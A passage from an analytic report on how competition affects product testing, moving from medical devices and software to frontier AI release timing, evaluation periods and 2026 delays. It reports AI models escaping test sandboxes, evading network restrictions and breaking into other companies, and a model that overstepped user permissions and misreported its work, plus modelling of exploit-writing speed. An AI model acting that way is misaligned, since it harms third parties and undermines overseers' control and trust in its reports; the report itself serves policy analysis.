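Many more firms entered, and the FDA required less of them before sale, yet there was no clear increase in harm. The fall in the second row is more surprising, and Rogers attributes it mainly to liability. A firm with a class II device could often defend itself in court by pointing out that the FDA had cleared it, and it lost this defence when the device moved to class I. Two further results support this explanation. The improvement came mostly from larger firms, which have more to lose in court than firms that could avoid liability through bankruptcy. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices after the defence had disappeared, safety did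 not detectably change.

These results are evidence against a simple race to the bottom, but only for familiar products. Rogers finds that relaxing the rules early in a device's life, while firms are still discovering how it can fail, can raise the risk. The study cannot separate the effect of competition from that of liability, because both changed when devices moved to class I. The fear of lawsuits might have improved devices enough to outweigh a small harm from added competition.

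### Buyers who can see the tests

Firms may test without being told to if buyers can see the results. Collard-Wexler, Grennan and Steck (2024), in *Regulating New Product Testing*, model this for coronary stents, small tubes that hold an artery open. The buyers are heart specialists who can read the evidence. They value a stent at

Q − (ρ/2)·σ²,

where Q is its expected quality, σ² measures how uncertain they are about that quality, and ρ is how much they dislike uncertainty. Testing reduces σ², so a well-tested stent sells better. The benefit shrinks with each test. If one test is as informative as everything known beforehand, it halves σ², and a second test brings it down to a third of its original level. The second test is then worth only a third as much to buyers as the first.

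A stent maker with a rival sells fewer stents, so it recovers less of the cost of a test. But better evidence can also win customers from the rival, which makes testing more profitable. When Collard-Wexler and colleagues fitted the model to American and European data for 2004 to 2013, the loss of sales was usually the larger effect, so competition mostly made firms test too little.

In this model, competition reduces testing because each firm has a smaller market over which to spread the cost of testing, not because firms skip tests to be first. Rivals could therefore test less than a single firm would even if a regulator fixed their release dates, unless the regulator also set a minimum amount of testing.

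In the model, a market with no rules produces about 63 per cent of the benefit that an ideal planner could achieve. Requiring every firm to run the same minimum number of tests raises this to 93 per cent, while letting firms choose their tests and then rejecting products with poor results raises it to only 78 per cent. No regulator has tried the three policies side by side.

### Software that firms can repair later

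A stent is hard to replace once it is in an artery, but a software company can send a correction, or patch, to every customer at almost no cost per copy. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003; journal version 2006) models how this affects the release date. Writing a patch costs about the same however many customers receive it, so a larger market increases the incentive to release early with more faults and fix them later.

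The running example shows why. Suppose a firm can spend $10 million on a patching system that prevents four-fifths of the harm its faults would otherwise cause. The harm remaining after t months of testing falls from 100·e^(−0.5t) to 20·e^(−0.5t), so the best release date is when 5 = 10·e^(−0.5t), after 1.4 months instead of 4.6. The firm's total cost, including the patching system, falls from $33 million to $27 million.

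If the patches cost 20, they would not be worthwhile, because the total cost would be 37 with them and 33 without. In a market twice as large, the other costs double but the patches still cost 20, so the total is 54 with patches and 66 without. The firm with more customers therefore releases the less tested product.

Competition moves the release date even earlier. In the two-firm version of the model by Arora and colleagues, the firm whose product is worth more to customers always releases earlier than a single firm would. Its product has more faults at first, and it spends more on patches. In the running example, the prizes are 95 and 60, and a short lead is enough to win the larger one. A firm that could patch would earn 65 by leading with an untested product and 33 by following, so it would rather lead.

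| | Months of testing | Expected harm without patches | Expected harm after any patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, no patches | 4.6 | 10 | 10 |
| One firm, patches | 1.4 | 50 | 10 |
| Leader in a race, no patches | 0.9 | 63 | 63 |
| Leader in a race, patches | 0 | 100 | 20 |

When firms in the race can patch their products after release, they stop testing altogether, but the harm also falls by about two-thirds. A short testing period is therefore a poor sign of danger for products that can be repaired. Arora and colleagues find that a single seller releases later than is best for society, because customers go without the product while they wait. Some competition could then help by making the seller release sooner.

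Customers can also find faults that testers miss. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) describes how programs such as Microsoft's Windows Error Reporting send details of failures from users' computers to the developer. Testing then continues after release, on far more machines than any firm owns.

These conclusions depend on the figure of four-fifths. A patch cannot recover stolen data or reverse an injury, and it doesn't protect customers who never install it. A firm that overestimates how much harm it can repair will release too early, for the same reason as a firm that underestimates the harm itself.

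### Aircraft, cars and other famous failures

Rogers suggests that the trade-off between approval rules and liability also exists in aviation and cars, but does not measure it there. Much of what people know about rushed vehicles comes from investigations of disasters. For example, Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Investigators can trace who decided what, and so show how commercial pressure might lead to a fault, but they cannot tell from such cases how often that happens.

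Suppose companies develop 1,000 products, 800 of which face a close rival. Exactly 2 per cent fail disastrously, whether or not they face a rival. An investigator who studies all 20 disasters will find a rival in 16 of them and may well conclude that competition causes disasters, although it has no effect here. The mistake is to look only at failures. Most of the 784 products that faced a rival and did not fail probably had worried managers and tight schedules too, but nobody investigates them.

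A case is more useful as the start of a comparison. Hermosilla began with Pfizer, whose heart drug torcetrapib failed in phase 3. Pfizer promised to look harder for drugs to license and announced a deal for another heart drug five months later. This one case couldn't show whether haste was general, but it suggested a question that Hermosilla could then study using the records of 20 companies, including their drugs that succeeded. A similar study of aircraft or cars would compare later faults in models that firms developed under pressure from a close rival with faults in models they developed without one.

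### What seems to decide the direction

Drugs, devices and software differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot prove which differences matter. Still, whether competition harms quality seems to depend in large part on four conditions.

A firm has more reason to test when buyers can tell whether its product has faults. Heart specialists can compare the evidence for two stents, but a patient can't tell how well a factory maintained the machines that made a pill. When buyers can judge quality, a firm also loses less by coming second with a better product, so it has less reason to race. But the stent model suggests that buyers' ability to spot faults is not enough to make competing firms test adequately.

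How easily a fault can be fixed matters as much as how soon it is noticed. Even a fault that can be patched will have harmed many people if it stays hidden for years.

Sellers' liability for harm may explain why device injuries fell after deregulation, and why the improvement came mainly from larger firms. Liability probably works less well for a new product, because neither the firm nor a court yet knows what a careful maker would have tested.

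A firm that does not control its release date has less to gain by stopping its tests early. Clinical trials ended many of the projects that drug companies had licensed, however much the companies had hurried. This protection depends on how thorough the checks are, and the December approvals suggest that officials can rush too. The protection also weakens after approval, when a firm under price pressure can still save money on its factory.

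## Testing periods and delayed releases of AI models

A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a drug, but developers of frontier AI models (the most capable models at any given time) largely choose their own release dates. They publish little about how long they test. Outsiders have learned about short tests mainly from leaks, and about delays mainly from company announcements.

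### From six months to a few days

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4, from 2023, went through six months of testing, while testers of the new o3 model had days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had less than a week in some cases and quotes one who called the change reckless.

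The two figures may measure different things. Six months could be the length of the whole testing programme for GPT-4, while a few days could be the time each group had to test o3.

The sources also said that OpenAI shortened the testing period to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. This is direct testimony about the effect of rivalry, but people who test models may not know why managers chose the date, even though they know how long they had for testing. Testers who thought they had enough time also had less reason to talk to a newspaper.

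The evaluation organisation METR made a similar complaint under its own name. It wrote that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes the statement, which also covers o4-mini. METR expected more effort to bring out better performance. A hurried test can therefore make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

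METR added that testing a model's capabilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risks. On that view, a longer testing period for o3 would have helped but would not have settled whether the model was safe.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

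The report also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training, instead of the version it released. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Another complaint concerned OpenAI's promise to test whether someone could adapt its models for purposes such as developing biological weapons. These tests involve fine-tuning a model, or training it further on specialised data, and they need outside experts. OpenAI had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. The company answered that no common standard requires them. If the complaint is right, OpenAI saved time by leaving out an expensive test, which is a more specific charge than having tested for too few days.

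Four days after the report, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the document that governs its testing. In it, OpenAI explains that it now releases better models more often and needs evaluations that suit "a faster cadence of model deployment". Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests for rough signs that it has reached a dangerous level of capability. Slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or tests by human experts, follow only if an internal group of senior staff asks for them. The rules on evaluation set no minimum number of days for testing.

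### Other testing periods on record

In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited outside researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 to test its upcoming models. Some outsiders may therefore have seen versions of o3 well before its last days of testing, but the invitation gave no start date for access.

Contracts can restrict evaluators from publishing such details. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints extracts from its contracts, which keep their terms confidential and require evaluators to get written approval before publishing research. OpenAI says it reviews their reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It also says that outside experts spent several weeks reviewing its safety work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. They examined OpenAI's methods for estimating the worst that a modified version could do,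 but did not repeat the experiments.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives 7 August 2026 as the date when OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks. OpenAI then ran further evaluations and released the model on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026). Testing therefore lasted at least 27 days.

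In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Model | Time | Reported by | Subject of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | People who spoke to the Financial Times, in The Decoder | Safety |
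| o3 (2025) | Days, in some cases under a week | The same people, in City AM | Risks and performance |
| o3 and o4-mini (2025) | "Relatively short" | METR, in TechCrunch | Performance with simple scaffolds |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Several weeks | OpenAI | OpenAI's own methods for judging the worst case |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | At least 27 days | OpenAI | Ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| Several OpenAI models, some unreleased (from November 2026) | Four months | Apollo Research, in thezvi | Whether models work covertly against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice |

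The times do not form a trend because the work differs from row to row. Apollo's four months are not a testing period in the sense used so far, since no release depends on them. All the rows concern OpenAI, so they also cannot show whether a company with fewer close rivals tests for longer.

### Why days are a poor measure of testing

OpenAI's argument about automation could be right. The next table shows how much difference automation might make in the running example if automated tests found faults ten times as fast, both for a firm without a rival and for the leader in the open race with a first prize of 95.

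| Case | Testing period | Expected harm remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No rival, original tests | 4.6 months | 10 |
| No rival, faster tests | 4 weeks | 1 |
| Race, original tests | 4 weeks | 63 |
| Race, faster tests | 6 days | 40 |

An outsider who knew only that a firm tested for four weeks could not tell whether its product was very safe or very dangerous. Better tests and rivalry can also combine to shorten testing. In the last row, the product is safer than the leader's was with the original tests, but the firm has used most of the improvement to release sooner.

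Choosing between these explanations for o3 requires knowing how many serious faults OpenAI's automated tests find and how many they miss. These tests probably work best on dangers that testers already know about. A person who spends weeks trying out a model may find a problem that nobody thought to write an automated test for.

Testing on checkpoints makes the dates harder to interpret. Suppose three months of testing on a checkpoint lowers the expected harm from 100 to 22, and the last part of training then introduces faults that add 20. The released model has an expected harm of 42, the same as if testers had spent only 1.7 months on the final version. If OpenAI is right that its checkpoints are nearly identical to its final models, the last part of training adds much less harm than in this example.

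A model that differs only slightly from its predecessor needs less testing. If an untested update would cause an expected harm of 30 instead of 100, the firm without a rival should test for 2.2 months instead of 4.6, which leaves an expected harm of 10 in both cases. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards and need few new tests of them. This is reasonable for small updates, but GPT-4 and o3 were major new models.

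Even without a rival, a firm may also shorten testing because each month of delay costs more. If growing sales doubled the cost of delay, the firm in the example would stop testing after 3.2 months, just as it did when it first faced a rival. More users could also mean more harm, which would lengthen testing again.

As with software patches, a company can reasonably test a model for less time if it runs the model on its own computers, where it can still change or withdraw the model after release. In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of its downloadable model to run more safety checks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the company could not take the model back once it was out, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*.

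Testers need access as well as time. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say that Apollo's staff may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Under these conditions, evaluators might learn less in four months inside the company than in a few weeks with the right people and documents.

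### Written rules that refer to rivals

OpenAI's framework has a clause on what the company may do if a competitor is less careful. It concerns AI systems that could significantly raise the risk of severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer builds or releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

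- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support this claim.

The clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards to respond faster after a rival has released a system, but not because it expects a rival to release one soon. As in the race models, a fast response makes going first less attractive, so a careless developer that knew about the clause might hold back. If that developer released anyway, the public could face two poorly protected systems instead of one.

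The third condition limits how far standards can fall. If two developers have the same clause and equally good safeguards, neither can invoke the clause because of the other, so it cannot start a decline between them. But a third company with weak safeguards could allow both to lower theirs to just above its own level. The first condition would do little to prevent this, because once one dangerous system is available, a second may add little to the overall risk.

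In its ordinary decisions, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. This does not require OpenAI to announce publicly that it is adjusting its standards.

Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause development for lack of adequate safeguards if it does not have a significant lead over its competitors. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead also lets a team take fewer risks. However, two closely matched companies with Anthropic's rule could both continue development without adequate safeguards because neither had a significant lead.

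Companies can change their own safety rules. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level, until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. In the same document, OpenAI says it expects to update the framework before any model reaches that level.

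On 1 September, two weeks after OpenAI announced the revision, its *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at that level. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. A rival trying to predict what OpenAI will do therefore has to consider how the company might rewrite a rule that becomes burdensome.

### Delays after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several delays in training or releasing models.

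OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI said that its stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output.

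GPT-6 Astra then came out in stages. Selected organisations had access first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most powerful cyber functions. OpenAI admitted that these limits would also block some legitimate work on security weaknesses, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. Even so, a staged release loses a company fairly little revenue because most sales can go ahead.

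On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. The company halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Because evaluation stopped too, the pause added no testing time. In a statement of 30 November, OpenAI said the pause had hurt it competitively and that it had decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) summarises the statement).

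### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In the clearest case of a company holding back a nearly finished product, OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026. It had planned to release the model as early as October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had asked for and acted without their permission. It was also more likely than GPT-6 to mislead them about what it had done.

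Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models but didn't stay within limits well enough.

Rivals were close enough for a delay to matter. Anthropic had released new versions of its best models in recent months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, so by waiting it gave up only the extra sales from an improved version, not all its income from a leading model. OpenAI might also have held the new version back for commercial reasons alone, because a model that exceeds its instructions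 and misreports its work is a poor product for businesses.

OpenAI announced the delay of its new model a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The meeting gave the company another reason to make its caution public.

Outside scientists mostly welcomed the decision. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much harm the delay prevented.

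Meta also delayed one of its Muse models in 2026 over safety concerns. An earlier incident may have influenced the decision. In August, Meta said that a Muse model had broken into another company after a mistake in setting up a security test gave the model internet access, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### From single delays to general requirements

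On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that a developer should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. The company wants these documents to become safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, but it calls this an aspiration.

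On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its safeguards from training to release. According to IT之家, the company acknowledged that its requirements slow releases and said they make it more confident that it can proceed safely. A standing requirement is better evidence of restraint than a single postponement, because the company has to accept the delay each time. But OpenAI did not say how many weeks the requirements would add, and it can shorten them again.

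Less than a week later, Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale and had struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Some staff wanted to stop training new models altogether, while others thought the problems could be solved.

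OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

The report shows that neither company releases everything it builds as soon as it can, but not how long the models had been ready or whether some would have been poor products anyway. The employees also told Axios they feared executives would put profit before safety, a choice that a company without rivals could also make.

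### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. It also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News, and said no safety incident had caused the six-week postponement.

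The pause in training is partial. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Besides the delay, the company is therefore giving up work that would have made its models more capable.

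Anthropic introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Fixed minimums like this are rare. The wait applies to internal research, so it would not by itself lengthen testing before a public release.

The financial cost of the delay is hard to judge. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November and reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day. Its value later fell to about $1.3 trillion, but shares in other AI companies were falling too.

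| Date | What the company held back | Length | Cost as the company described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release | 2 weeks | "Great cost and delays" from the wider security work |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A competitive cost |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given | No figure |
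| November 2026 | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | "Costly delays" |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's general release of new advanced models | No end date given | "Costly delays" |

### Rivalry and other causes

People learn about rushed testing from employees who leak complaints, and about delays from companies that publicise their own caution. A company that quietly tested for an extra month in 2025, or dropped a planned test in 2026, may not appear in the record. So comparing the few days of testing for o3 with the later delays may not show whether rivalry stopped mattering between 2025 and late 2026.

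The incidents of 2026 would also have led a firm without rivals to test for longer. In the running example, if a firm learned that its untested product would cause an expected harm of 200 instead of 100, it would test for 6.0 months instead of 4.6. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations during tests that summer, so both companies had reason to raise their estimates of harm at about the same time. They may have become more cautious even though competition was as strong as before.

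California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The case could help researchers study rivalry if it reveals internal documents on why the company chose particular release dates.

The companies' proposals suggest that they see competition as an obstacle to caution. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for capability limits that all developers would agree not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models (The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). A week later, OpenAI argued that shared standards would keep the more careful companies from falling behind, as InfoCom reports. Amodei wants a law because he thinks nothing else would make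 every company comply. He also rejects a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

These statements are weaker evidence than a costly decision. A company may sincerely want a common rule, but it may prefer rules that burden smaller competitors, or hope to share the blame for its own pace with others. Barez warned that companies could capture regulation for their own benefit.

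Late in 2026, both companies were holding back models more powerful than those they sold. This could be a joint late release of the kind in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, with each company waiting because the other is waiting. Or each may think its own models are too dangerous to release, whatever the other does. If one company releases a much better model, the first explanation predicts that the other will release soon afterwards, even with some of its planned safety work unfinished, while the second predicts that it will continue that work until it is satisfied.

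Anthropic has said it will extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. If OpenAI releases a stronger model before then, Anthropic's decision will be some evidence of how much a rival's progress affects the company, though the decision could have other causes. A better test would compare many models, using records of when each was ready to release, which tests its developer planned, which of those it dropped, and when it expected a rival to release.

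## Which assumptions of the models hold for frontier AI

Release dates would be easier to interpret if we knew which model fits the industry. The timing games rest on seven main assumptions, and only some of them hold for frontier AI developers in 2026.

### The value of being first

Race models assume that the leader earns more than the follower. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) traces this advantage to technology that rivals cannot quickly copy, control of scarce assets, and customers who find it hard to switch. It also gives reasons why a follower may do better. Golder and Tellis found that pioneers often failed in the markets they studied, and that the early market leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

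Leads in AI have been short. The research group Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the leading closed American models by just over four months. In the same article, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats", despite their many users. Customers may find it harder to switch providers as AI agents become part of their daily work.

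The race should be weaker if releasing first brings only a short lead. In the running example, the first prize exceeds the second by 35, and the leader in an open race releases after 0.9 months. If the difference were 10, the leader would release after 2.3 months, and the remaining expected harm would be 31 instead of 63. But a lead of a few weeks may be worth more than the sales it brings if a company is about to raise money from investors who doubt that its advantage will last.

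Some people expect the prize to last much longer. If AI systems did most AI research, the first developer to have such systems could use each generation of models to build the next, and its rivals might never catch up. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) describes a September paper, with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, which warns that AI could soon speed up its own development. The frequent changes of lead so far are weak evidence against a lasting lead, because people still did most of the research during that period.

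This prize would go to the first company to build and use such a model, even if another company sold one first. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that releasing a model lets rivals use it for their own research or train their models on its output, which shrinks the developer's lead. A developer hoping for a lasting lead would therefore have reason to hurry its training and internal use, but to keep its best model to itself.

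### Releases that a developer can reverse

In most of the timing models, a firm releases once and cannot take the product back. This describes open-weight models well, because anyone can keep a copy. People can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Many models altered in this way are available on Hugging Face and other sites, according to Tom's Hardware.

The assumption does not fit a model that runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can still correct or withdraw it. The developer can also release such a model in stages, which lowers the cost of delay. In the running example, if sales to a limited group covered half that cost and added no harm, a firm without a rival would test for 6.0 months before general release instead of 4.6.

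### Early access for defenders

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues calculate how long defenders of computer systems should have a new model before its general release. Until then, attackers have to keep using the previous generation.

Defenders have more to do than attackers. They must find a flaw in a program, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw, or work it out from a patch, and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Each attempt at a step takes a week, and its chance of success depends on the AI model used. For example, an attempt to write an exploit succeeds 26 per cent of the time with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 14 per cent with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

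The paper's probabilities imply these average times for a single flaw, leaving out exploits based on patches.

| Defenders' model | Attackers' model | Weeks to ship a patch | Weeks to write an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 35 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 12 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10 | 7 |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 12 |

Better models speed up both sides, but they help attackers more. In the full game with two flaws, giving everyone Mythos instead of GPT-4o makes attacks about a quarter more frequent and hardly changes the defenders' losses. If defenders get Mythos 24 weeks before attackers do, their losses fall by about a quarter, and this is the best head start in the paper's main case. With only one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks.

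Anthropic ran a programme of this kind, Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos. Before the model's public release, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. This shows that early access can help defenders, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws attackers would have found.

The paper supports having an early-access window better than it supports any particular length. Early access was the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations that varied the probabilities. But the probabilities are estimates by a language model that played five security experts, and Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what delay costs a developer. They chose a cost from the range in which the best policy is a limited window. The developer in their model also counts the defenders' losses in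 full, whereas a real company would probably give those losses less weight and choose a shorter window.

The calculation leaves out rival developers, who could end the defenders' head start. If open-weight models are just over four months behind in hacking, as they are in general ability, attackers would have an equally good model after about 18 weeks, even if the developer waited 24 weeks. A close competitor's general release could end the head start within a few weeks.

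### Danger before release

If danger starts only at release, more testing can only make a product safer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that danger starts earlier, because staff may misuse an internal model, the model may act against their intentions, and outsiders may steal its parameters.

The incidents of 2026, in which the testing itself caused the harm, support this view. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Gioino reports that Anthropic's models broke into three companies while running without the monitoring that covers its public versions.

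AI Futures Notes argues that delaying public release can raise the total risk if a company keeps using the model internally. The greatest danger, on this view, is that a model with unintended goals could automate AI research and pass those goals on to its successors long before the company released any of them. Meanwhile, outsiders would know less about what AI could do and would lack the newest models for safety research and defence.

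Suppose that each month in which a firm uses an AI model that outsiders cannot use or study adds an expected harm of 20. In the running example, testing for 4.6 months lowers the harm from release from 100 to 10, but the wait adds 92, so the total is 102, slightly more than if the firm had released the model untested. Total harm would be lowest, at about 77, with 1.8 months of testing. If the wait added only 2 a month, 4.6 months of testing would bring the total down to 19. Whether testing for that long reduces total harm therefore depends on how much harm the gap between internal and public models causes, which nobody has measured.

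The post accepts that delay probably reduces misuse by people in the short term. It also acknowledges that other companies can use a model released early to speed up their own research, which it considers a serious drawback. The post calls its overall recommendation tentative.

Another option is to test models before using them internally. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company should register each new version of a model with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using it for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Anthropic has a similar voluntary rule, under which it waits 14 days before a new model can help with research.

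The proposal would let a company continue training the model during the wait. But a rule on internal use is harder to enforce than one on public release, because outsiders cannot see when internal use begins.

### What rivals can see

In the open race, each firm knows when its rival has a product ready. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with a deployment lag, firms see each other's releases but not each other's internal work, which is closer to the situation of AI companies.

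A company may know that a rival has a better model without knowing when it will be released, and neither the open race nor the fully hidden one describes this case well. According to AI Futures Notes, Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it publicly, but had not made it generally available four months later.

Epoch's count of seventeen changes of lead in 28 months gives a hazard rate of about 0.6 a month. A firm in the running example that faced this rate and could not see its rivals would test for 2.0 months, compared with 4.6 months alone and 0.9 in an open race. This is only a rough guide to the threat from rivals, because the rate at which someone overtakes the leader may differ from the rate at which a rival releases before a firm that is still testing.

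### Repeated releases

The models usually describe two similar firms that compete once. Frontier AI has few developers, but more than two. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the European Union's safety rules for advanced AI models say they assumed the rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

*Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology* predicts that when firms compete on price, the same firm will make every new adoption. Frontier AI companies compete again every few months, but the lead changes often, which does not fit that prediction.

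Repeated races can give firms a reason to keep an agreement to release late. Suppose that in the running example a lead of three days is enough to win the full first prize of 95. In a single race, a firm that releases just before the agreed date of 4.6 months earns 62 instead of 47, so the agreement fails. Now suppose that there may be more rounds, and that after one breach the firms race in every later round and earn 27 each. A firm that breaks the agreement gains 15 once and loses 20 in each later round. It does better to keep the agreement if each round has at least a 43 per cent chance of being followed by another.

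A lasting lead would remove this restraint. If companies think the next model could decide who automates AI research first, they may not expect another round in which a rival could respond. They would then have no reason to hold back in the decisive round. If they could predict when that round would come, they would have less reason to hold back in earlier rounds too.

Restraint is also harder when some competitors stay outside the arrangement. A threat to race cannot deter a firm that is already racing. American companies that slowed down together could lose customers to cheaper Chinese models and might face accusations of collusion. Von Thun warns in Tom's Hardware against a "safety cartel". In the same article, Kristy Loke of King's College London attributes calls for slower development to both real safety concerns and commercial anxiety.

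### What tests can find

The firm in the running example knows that testing finds each fault at a rate of 0.5 a month. For an AI model, this rate is uncertain, and some faults may never appear in tests.

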